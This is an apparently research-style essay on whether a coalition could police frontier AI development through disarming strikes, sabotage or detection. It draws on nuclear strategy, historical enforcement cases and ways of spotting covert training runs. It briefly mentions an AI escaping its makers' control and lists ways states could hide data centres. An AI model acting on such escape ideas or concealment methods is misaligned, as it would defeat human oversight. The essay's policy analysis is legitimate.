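An attacker could also stop anyone from ordering the use of the weapons. The United States controls its nuclear forces through more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit, so hacking is more likely to work than bombing. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these command systems. Hackers might blind the warning systems or delay orders long enough for the attacker to destroy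 launchers and submarines.

Disrupting the victim's communications would only delay its response. Fearon points out that the victim would eventually restore them, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate their nuclear networks from all others (air-gapping) and have crews check orders against random codes printed on paper. An attacker has to keep access to such a network for a long time to plant software in it, and a victim that discovers the intrusion may interpret it as the start of a nuclear attack. Public tests of AI hacking use more ordinary networks, so they give only a rough idea of AI's chances against nuclear ones.

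Killing a country's leaders or cutting their communications might not stop its forces from retaliating. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for a commander who concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a semi-automated system for retaliating if the leadership was dead or out of contact, and Russia reportedly still has it. North Korea announced in 2022 that its forces would strike automatically if an attack endangered its command system. States that copied these arrangements would be harder to disarm, but an accident or a rogue officer would be more likely to start a war.

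### Whether survivability is eroding

The worry that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy predates current AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and made the same case in 2023. No state has attempted a disarming strike since 2006, but this is weak evidence that one would fail, because leaders might hold back even from a strike that would work.

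The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have done the best-known recent work on counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. Pimpale reports their 2017 finding that missiles have become much more accurate since the Cold War, and that further improvements could reduce the average error to a few metres. Cold War planners needed huge explosions to be sure of destroying a missile silo, and the fallout would have killed millions. With accurate missiles, planners could use very small warheads, which lowers the estimated death toll to tens of thousands. Accuracy therefore removes the protection that concrete gave to silos and some of the moral horror that has restrained leaders, but it doesn't help an attacker find submarines.

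Aschenbrenner goes further, claiming, as Goldstein and Salib summarise him, that a superintelligence would find an enemy's nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They think he may be right, but note that the weapons are simple machines not connected to any network, and that their locations are among a government's best-kept secrets. The drones would also have to cross a defended country and reach submarines hundreds of feet underwater without any of them revealing the attack. Aschenbrenner's claim depends on his wider forecast of a century of military progress in a decade and has little other support.

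Pimpale makes a more detailed argument based on cost. He thinks a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses an arms race. AI that did most of the engineering could make interceptors, satellites and drones much cheaper for the leader while its rival's costs stayed the same. He expects that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

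His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies he uses as examples, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, the cost of building and launching the hardware would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale thinks some of this is possible, since components such as satellite star trackers are expensive mainly because of testing and design. But in his missile example, even a tenfold saving would only bring the cost of an interceptor down to that of the missile it stops. An interceptor in low orbit also spends most of its time over the wrong part of the world, so the leader would need many of them for each missile.

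Pimpale's argument also holds only if the gap in costs lasts until the building is finished. A rival one year behind would have the same AI engineers a year later, but a constellation of satellites takes years to launch. The rival would see the launches and could start building decoys. The argument is stronger against an outsider with too few chips to run millions of AI engineers, even if it copied the software.

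### What a leader could know and what it could test

Before ordering a disarming strike, the coalition would need to know where every weapon was, including any the outsider had never shown, and which apparent weapons were decoys. It would also need to know whether its software would work inside the outsider's networks and what submarine commanders would do when they stopped receiving orders.

The coalition could test some parts of the attack in advance. Its navy could hunt its own submarines, its interceptors could fire at its own decoys, and its hackers could attack a copy of the outsider's network. But the copy would be only as good as the coalition's spying, and the outsider's decoys might look different. Finding a submarine where the AI predicted would be good evidence about that submarine, but it would not show how many others the AI had missed.

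Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate such a strike's chance of success, because nobody can rehearse hitting hundreds of real targets within the same few minutes. If the outcome at each launcher is independent, an attacker needs a success rate of about 99.95% per launcher for a 90% chance of destroying all 200. To be 95% confident of that rate, it would need about 6,000 successful tests in a row, against targets that behaved like the real ones.

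The RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a stronger claim, that no computer may ever be able to combine sensor data well enough to find every weapon. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Neither Fearon nor Geist can rule out a method of detection that nobody has thought of. Fearon doubts that defining superintelligence is useful, since nobody can yet conceive of its abilities, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reason to worry about a surprise, but a coalition can hardly plan to police the world with an ability it cannot describe.

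A person would also have to decide whether to strike. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it and launch hundreds of warheads. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even when only the United States had atomic weapons.

### Whether partial erosion would be enough for coercion

A coalition might not need a perfect strike if it only wanted to frighten an outsider into closing some data centres. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether being able to destroy, say, 295 of the outsider's 300 missiles would matter. Most academic theorists think it would not, since the few remaining weapons could still do unacceptable damage. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that an enemy who knows this will take American threats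 more seriously. How much damage is acceptable is a political question, so better sensors would not settle it.

Policing is an especially poor reason to accept such a risk, because the coalition would have to threaten the outsider again whenever the outsider started a new project. If each confrontation carried a 2% chance of nuclear war, the chance of war over 15 years of annual confrontations would be about 26%. A government might accept that risk if it were convinced that the forbidden AI would kill everyone. The outsider presumably would not be convinced, because if it were, it would have stopped on its own.

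The coalition can intimidate the outsider only if the outsider knows how exposed it is. Winter-Levy notes that the outsider might not notice an advantage that came from better analysis of images the coalition already collected. The coalition could prove its ability by telling the outsider where its launchers were, but the crews would then move them and change their routines. The outsider could see satellites and interceptors without such proof, but they would give it years of warning.

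There may be short periods when an outsider is unusually exposed. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. Winter-Levy thinks such periods depend on whether AI improves faster than threatened states can respond. AI might do so in a rapid intelligence explosion, though armed forces would still need time to test new systems and train people to use them.

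Fear of a disarming strike could do harm well before AI made one possible. Fearon expects a state whose forces looked vulnerable to build more weapons and take more risks with them. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so an outsider might attack the coalition's projects to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise treats beliefs about progress as a separate influence on how much risk states accept when they add AI to their nuclear forces. A coalition that boasted about its lead could therefore make its main outsider more dangerous without gaining more control over it.

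### Riding out a rival's advantage

Mueller has since co-written *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which assumes nobody can be sure of winning the race. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. If the country could withstand a rival's first use of AGI, the rival would gain less by attacking, and Washington would have less reason to panic about coming second. Frelinger and Mueller take the idea from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and do not present it as a plan to win the race or slow it down.

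*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives one reason to prefer this approach to threats of sabotage: a state that reached superintelligence first could stop its rival from carrying them out.

China can also become more resilient by dispersing its data centres, adding decoys and hardening its command systems. Each step would reduce what a coalition could achieve with a given lead in AI. Because many of these measures are cheap, a nuclear-armed outsider could probably keep its deterrent even if it remained well behind in AI.

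Rideout seems to offer less protection against an AI that escapes its makers' control, the danger that best justifies policing. Hardened data centres and better defences could blunt a Chinese attack, but they would not stop a Chinese laboratory from building such an AI. To close that laboratory, a coalition would still need Beijing's agreement.

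## Historical cases: small groups that tried to police others

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union did not, yet the United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building them. The other two cases in this section are Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade and the attacks on nuclear programmes since 1981, most of them by Israel and the United States. In all three, a state with clear superiority tried, or could have tried, to forbid others something. The main questions for each case are how large the enforcer's lead was, how well it could monitor others, what force it used, what it gave up, how long the effect lasted and what ended it. Real governments made these choices with lives at stake, but nobody can rerun the events, so historians still argue about what would have happened otherwise.

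### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American lead was just over four years. That is at least four times the six to 12 months by which American AI companies are said to lead Chinese ones, and during those four years the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb.

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly. According to DOE (1993), the US energy department, the stockpile held 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives higher numbers: 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. By either count, the arsenal was tiny while the Soviet programme was young and became large only as the monopoly was ending. The Air Force had a few dozen bombers that could carry the weapons. In April 1947, when the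 new Atomic Energy Commission first reported to President Truman, none of the bombs was assembled.

Hardly anyone knew this. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the commission. McMahon complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Secrecy hid the weakness from Moscow, but it also kept Congress and the public from judging how useful the monopoly was.

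The United States first tried to bargain. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines, and would inspect every country. The Security Council would punish violators, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed that every country first ban and destroy the weapons and then discuss controls. A UN commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

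The disagreement over who should act first was another case of the commitment problem. Under Baruch's plan, Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its research while the Americans kept their arsenal, which was nine bombs at the time by the Energy Department's count. Moscow could not be sure that the Americans would ever hand the bombs over. Under the Soviet plan, Washington would have given up its only advantage over a much larger army in return for a promise. A coalition that offered to share AI or restrain itself only after everyone else had accepted inspection would be making a proposal much like Baruch's.

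Others wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic capacity of any country that was not a firm ally before that country could become a threat.

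One reason the government did not do this is that its intelligence officers knew little about where the Soviet reactors and laboratories were. American aircraft did not regularly photograph the Soviet interior until 1956. The officers also misjudged when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Several American scientists had guessed in 1945 that it would need three to five years, but Groves expected it to take as many as 20. On 20 September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks before. An Air Force weather plane had picked up radioactive debris from the test over the North Pacific, but the analysts who wrote the estimate did not know what it meant.

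Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, also shortened the lead by passing the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb closely copied that design. The Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and find its own uranium, which took most of the four years. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has no such work to do if they have the chips to run the model.

Force would also have killed many people and might not have worked. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe. Many American leaders also thought a surprise attack immoral, and Truman publicly rejected preventive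 war in 1950. American leaders also believed they had years left, so they did not have to decide in 1948 or 1949.

The American atomic monopoly did not work very well as a threat either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off the land routes to West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. The United States responded with an airlift. If sole possession of the bomb did not persuade Stalin to leave Berlin's roads open, a lead of some months in AI may not persuade a rival to close its laboratories. The comparison is a little unfair to an AI coalition, which might be able to sabotage a project without killing anyone, whereas the atomic monopoly only let Washington threaten to destroy cities.

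### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, and from then until 1867 Britain tried to end everyone else's. This campaign is the best example of one state policing others for a very long time. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

After the defeat of Napoleon, no other navy could match Britain's. It kept squadrons off West Africa, in the Caribbean and off South America, and it could spot slave ships fairly well because they had to spend weeks on the open ocean. But it had no right to stop most of the ships it saw. The law of the time protected merchant ships from search by foreign navies in peacetime, so a slave trader could escape by raising the flag of a country that had not signed a search treaty with Britain. Kaufmann and Pape note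 that Britain never obtained treaties with every maritime state. The United States banned slave imports in 1808 but did almost nothing until 1862 to keep slave traders from using its flag.

Even with a treaty, the rules of evidence mattered. Early agreements let the navy seize a ship only if there were slaves on board, so a captain could wait off the coast with an empty hold until the patrol left. Later treaties, such as the one with Spain in 1835, also allowed seizure for carrying the equipment of the trade, including shackles, extra planking for a slave deck, or far more water than a crew would drink. A rule against AI development would need a similar provision. Inspectors who had to catch a forbidden model in training would usually come too late. If they could act on an undeclared cluster of chips, they would have more time but would also make more mistakes.

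By the usual count, the Royal Navy seized about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. From 1811 to 1850, slave ships carried 2.1 million people across the Atlantic, by Kaufmann and Pape's figures. The patrols therefore freed roughly one person for every 14 the traders carried. They may also have deterred some voyages, but the trade continued.

The Atlantic slave trade ended because of pressure on the states at either end of it. Britain paid some governments, including £400,000 to Spain under a treaty of 1817, and coerced others. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same with Brazilian ships. In 1850, after a short conflict in which British warships entered Brazilian waters, Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large importer, followed in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape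 credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest.

*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, puts more weight on diplomacy. It describes decades of negotiation that produced one of the first international treaty regimes, backed by military force. The two accounts are compatible, since Britain started alone and had to build a broad coalition, treaty by treaty, before its naval superiority was of much use.

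Britain was careful about whom it coerced. It used force against Portugal and Brazil, but when the French public became angry about British searches in 1841, it negotiated, and in 1845 it agreed to suspend its search treaty with France. Britain also had a war scare with the United States in 1841. French and American observers suspected that the patrols were a cover for controlling the seas, even though Britain had given up its own slave trade first. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the quarrel with France led Britain to seek an alliance with Russia, which encouraged the tsar to take risks that contributed to the Crimean War.

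Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost it 1.78% of national income a year for 60 years, with ships, diplomacy and courts accounting for only 0.05% of national income. Nearly all the rest came from Britain's own abstention, including the lost slave trade, smaller exports to the West Indies and more expensive sugar. (The items add up to 1.95%, so some presumably overlap.) Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. About 5,000 British people died, mostly of disease.

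A coalition that stopped its own AI development would face similar costs. Satellites, inspectors and hackers might be cheap compared with the products and growth it gave up, and it would also fall behind any outsiders who kept building. The British had expected other nations to follow their example quickly, but for decades most did not.

Kaufmann and Pape think Parliament kept paying for the patrols against the slave trade because Protestant Dissenters, who saw slavery as one of several evils corrupting England, held the balance between the parties at several key moments. A study by Gwee and Tan, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), looked at the votes on withdrawing the patrols and found that members who supported the patrols did so mainly because they opposed the trade on principle. These findings give some hope that an elected government could enforce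 a rule for decades, but the policy relied on a committed minority and a lucky balance between the parties. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against making a legend of the campaign, and concludes that governments should use force sparingly and think harder about alternatives.

### Osirak and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad, before it started operating. Israel had a much better air force than Iraq, and the target was a single building at a known location. The raid was a military success, and all the pilots returned.

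The Osirak raid may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money to the work after the raid. It uses political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds as an operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

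The disagreement is about what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. If Saddam would have used it to make plutonium within a few years, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Sceptics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. They think the raid led Iraq to replace a programme that foreigners could watch with a secret one. Inspectors largely missed the secret programme, and the outside world learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had brought on that war by invading Kuwait, and the war and the years of inspection that followed stopped the programme.

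Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 is the best example of a single strike working. It destroyed a nearly finished reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, which Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the ruins. There is no sign that it tried to build another, and a civil war began in 2011.

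Syria was an easy target because it had one essential building, it relied on a foreign supplier, and its own experts could not easily replace what it lost. Even so, Israel and the United States identified the reactor only months before it could have started. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli institute INSS, lists sanctions, condemnation and war, especially with a neighbour, as risks of such attacks. It adds that waiting sometimes brings a better solution, as in Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme after negotiations.

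### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. A centrifuge separates the isotopes of uranium by spinning it very fast. Stuxnet is the best-documented case of sabotage by software. International inspectors visited the plant regularly, so outsiders can compare the worm's reputed effects with the inspection records.

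Inspectors saw Iran remove about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the turn of 2010. Iran replaced them within months. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found the evidence that the Stuxnet worm did serious damage circumstantial and inconclusive. Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the period, and she suggested that the worm might even have helped Iran by making it fix weaknesses in the plant. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argued that the operation needed so much intelligence, engineering and testing that it favoured strong states over weak ones, and that it gave the strong only a slight advantage.

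Both conclusions are relevant to a coalition that hopes to disable data centres quietly. Its superiority would help, since few outsiders could carry out such an operation. But covert tools work only for a short time, and security researchers found the worm in 2010. The saboteurs also had an unusual source of information in the inspectors' public reports, which described the plant they were attacking.

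### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

Iran is the largest test so far. Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined by attacking the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. On 28 February 2026 the two countries started a second, longer war, which they justified largely as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. They were vastly superior to Iran militarily, and before the first attack they had excellent information about it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had been carrying out almost daily inspections.

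President Trump claimed that the June 2025 strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Days later, Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency's first assessment put the setback at a few months. Davenport (2025), in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, found that the head of the IAEA also put it at months. Later American estimates were somewhat better for the attackers. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months before the strikes, and in nine months to a year after them.

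The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. That estimate assumes Iran starts work on one, so it is a lower limit on the delay if Iran has not started. The physical damage has lasted longer. The Institute for Science and International Security judged in its *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, based on satellite images from five months after the war, that Iran could no longer enrich uranium or make centrifuges in significant numbers. In October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said he had seen no evidence that Iran had repaired the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026).

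Two months into the second war, the estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. The Straits Times attributes this to American attacks having concentrated on conventional forces and to there being few nuclear targets left that bombers could destroy safely. Reuters (2026) reported in June that the IAEA's own assessment had hardly changed either. The second war is therefore weak evidence about what bombing does to nuclear plants, but it does provide good evidence that bombing cannot easily solve the remaining problem.

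That problem is a stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% that bombs need. The IAEA thinks it would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and that about half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan. Nobody outside Iran can confirm where it is now. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst, told Reuters in a dispatch carried by The Straits Times that it was probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* adds that some centrifuges probably survived, possibly at a plant that inspectors had never seen. The IAEA was due to visit that plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

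Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran says talks about inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens to attack the same facilities again, according to the Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Whether or not this is the real reason, the attackers now know much less about the programme than they did before the bombing. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

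Iran has also been building underground. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026) describes a tunnel complex two kilometres south of Natanz, which Iran began in 2020 and the United States did not strike in June 2025. Analysts have counted more traffic there in satellite images this year than ever before, but cannot tell whether the complex contains centrifuges. The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran is building a second site unusually fast, which was first visible in December 2025 and whose purpose nobody outside Iran knows. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has hurried to test weapons that may penetrate deeper than the bombs it used in 2025.

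Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told Reuters that this makes it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He said that practical know-how can be destroyed, even though knowledge survives bombing. This damage is hard to measure, but if he is right, the delay to Iran's program may be longer than the intelligence estimates suggest. For AI, this would be an argument for watching researchers as well as buildings, though killing researchers would be a terrible way to enforce a rule meant to protect everybody.

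The losses and disruption have been much greater than those from Osirak. The Pentagon counts 23 American service members killed since February 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Iran choked off the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20% of the world's oil passes, and set off an energy crisis. In August, Ben Ari (2026) wrote in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support. Rai (2026) reported in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* that in late November Trump was threatening to hit the tunnels near Natanz if strikes resumed, while Qatar and Pakistan carried messages between the two sides.

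### The cases side by side

| Case | Enforcer's superiority | What it could see | Force it used | What it paid | Effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Sole nuclear power for four years | Very little inside the Soviet Union | None | No direct cost | Did not stop the Soviet programme | The Soviet test |
| Slave trade, 1807–67 | Dominant navy | Ships at sea, often under false flags | Patrols, seizures, a short war with Brazil | About 5,000 lives; 1.78% of income a year, mostly from its own abstention | Slight for decades, then lasting | Brazil and Cuba enforced their own bans |
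| Osirak, 1981 | Much better air force | The reactor, but little of the programme that followed | One air raid | Condemnation | Slower route, but a larger and hidden effort | The Gulf War and inspections |
| Syria, 2007 | Much better air force | One building, found late | One air raid | Very little | No known revival | Success, then civil war |
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | Rare skill in cyber operations | Detailed knowledge of the plant | Sabotage by software | Loss of a secret method | Months at most | Iran replaced the machines |
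| Iran, since June 2025 | Vast military superiority | Daily inspections before, almost none after | Two air campaigns | 23 American dead in the second war; an oil crisis | About six months on the estimated time to a bomb; plants still unrepaired | Unresolved in November 2026 |

The enforcer was far stronger in every row, so superiority explains very little of the difference between them. The number of essential targets and the enforcer's ability to find them explain more. So does what the state controlling the territory did or allowed. The slave trade stopped for good when Brazil and Cuba decided to stop it, and Iraq's programme stopped when inspectors could go where they liked.

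### Where the analogy with AI holds, and where it fails

The strongest similarity between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is that making either requires a large plant. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that inspectors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because it requires big, visible installations, whereas a state can assemble the weapon in small laboratories. Training a frontier model likewise requires large, visible installations, while running one can be done in small ones. In both fields, the enforcer's best opportunity therefore comes before the weapon or model exists.

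That opportunity had passed in Iran. The bombs wrecked the enrichment plants, but the uranium the plants had already enriched became the main worry. Model weights would be a worse problem because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

After the attacks in Iraq and Iran, outsiders also knew less about the nuclear programmes there. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that such strikes may halt a programme for a while but can drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. An AI coalition should expect a similar loss of information. A state that allowed inspectors into its data centres would probably throw them out after the first missile, and the coalition would then have worse evidence for choosing its second target than it had for its first.

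Uranium enriched to 60% has no peaceful use, so finding it is strong evidence of a weapons programme, while a cluster of 100,000 chips may be running a customer service product, and closing it would hurt businesses and patients. But nearly everyone who wants such a cluster has to buy chips that a few firms make. That is a better choke point than Britain ever had against the slave trade, where it chased ships for decades before it could close the markets that bought the slaves. The United States has also used other countries' dependence on it to stop nuclear programmes. In the 1970s and 1980s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for their defence, and both gave up their efforts to build a bomb.

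A six-month delay achieves little if the aim of a war is to keep Iran from ever getting a bomb, but in an AI race it would double a six-month lead. The leader would still have to use the extra months for something, such as safety research or an agreement, or repeat the attack twice a year against a target that learned from each one.

None of the states attacked in these cases had nuclear weapons. The United States did nothing against the Soviet Union, which then had no bomb but had a huge army, and Britain gave way to France while coercing Brazil. The cases therefore support the nuclear analysis, which suggests that small coalitions police weak states. No coalition in these cases forced an equal to give up something it thought vital.

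Two differences favour an AI coalition. Its AI might read satellite images, trade records and intercepted messages far better than any earlier intelligence service could, so it might avoid a surprise like the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The danger would also threaten countries outside the coalition. Brazilian planters profited from the slave trade until Britain stopped it. A government that believed its own AI laboratory might kill its citizens, however, would have a reason to close it without any threat from abroad.

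### Why the cases give no success rate

Four attacks are too few to give a reliable success rate. Syria looks like a success and Stuxnet more or less like a failure, but judgements about Osirak and Iran are unsettled. If two of the four had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 7% and 93%. The cases are also not independent, since Iran buried its plants partly because it had watched what happened to Iraq's.

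The way the cases were selected is a bigger problem than their number. Kaufmann and Pape chose the slave trade because it was the most extreme example of its kind, and found only one clear case of such costly moral action. It can show that a state may keep up enforcement for 60 years, but not how often states would. Lists of attacks on nuclear programmes leave out the programmes that governments abandoned after a quiet threat or never started for fear of one.

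Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* partly addresses this by including cases in which governments considered bombing a nuclear facility but did not. It finds that actual attacks are relatively rare. He and Sarah Kreps had already compared the cases statistically in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), which covers the instances between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do so when they had recently fought the other country, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Their companion article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), concludes that bombing can delay a nuclear programme.

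This is better evidence than any single case, but it covers only the targets that governments picked. A coalition policing AI could not limit itself to hostile or convenient targets, because a dangerous system in a friendly democracy would be just as dangerous. Suppose that half of all outside projects were easy to stop, with an 80% chance of success for each, and half were hard, with a 10% chance. Governments that attacked only the easy ones would succeed 80% of the time. A coalition that had to go after all of them would stop 45% on average, and its failures would include the best-hidden and best-defended projects.

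## Evidence on detection: whether covert AI development can be seen

How many hidden projects a coalition would miss depends on what signs the projects leave and how closely the coalition can look. Researchers have mostly relied on engineering judgement and trade records to study this, because it is hard to run a trial in which one team hides a large data centre and another searches for it. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". This suggests that they cannot yet do it well, although an agency that could would probably keep that secret.

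### What a large training run gives away

The largest training runs are conspicuous. Berkeley statistician William Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The Texas site is larger than Central Park. A modern AI chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws roughly 1.5 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 150 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

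Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Allison and Herzog report that commercial satellites now take detailed pictures every day, and that thermal sensors can pick up the heat of reactors and enrichment plants. Software that searches for such heat has shown early promise, but it performs poorly when a state disguises a site. A state could put its chips next to an aluminium smelter, which already uses hundreds of megawatts, or in a tunnel like those near Natanz.

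Electricity use is harder to hide, because a large site needs either a high-capacity connection to the grid or its own generators and a steady supply of fuel. But it would not reveal a small project. One with 1,000 chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, roughly as much as a hospital.

Network traffic reveals little about a training run when all the chips are in one building, because they exchange their data inside it. It could reveal a run spread over many small sites, unless the developer disguised the traffic.

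Researchers can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. To avoid this signal, a government can have its researchers keep publishing harmless papers.

Human sources can report what a laboratory is training, which none of the other signals reveals directly. The public evidence on how well they do this for AI is thin and not encouraging. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. They were surprised even though DeepSeek published its models. The officials may have ignored warnings, so this is only weak evidence about the intelligence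 agencies. The same article argues that China can watch American laboratories more easily than the United States can watch Chinese ones, because American companies have lax security and China's government puts fewer limits on its counterintelligence.

### Counting chips

A coalition might do better by counting chips as they are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. According to the paper, a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret today, but stealing enough chips, for example in transport, gets easier the fewer a project needs.

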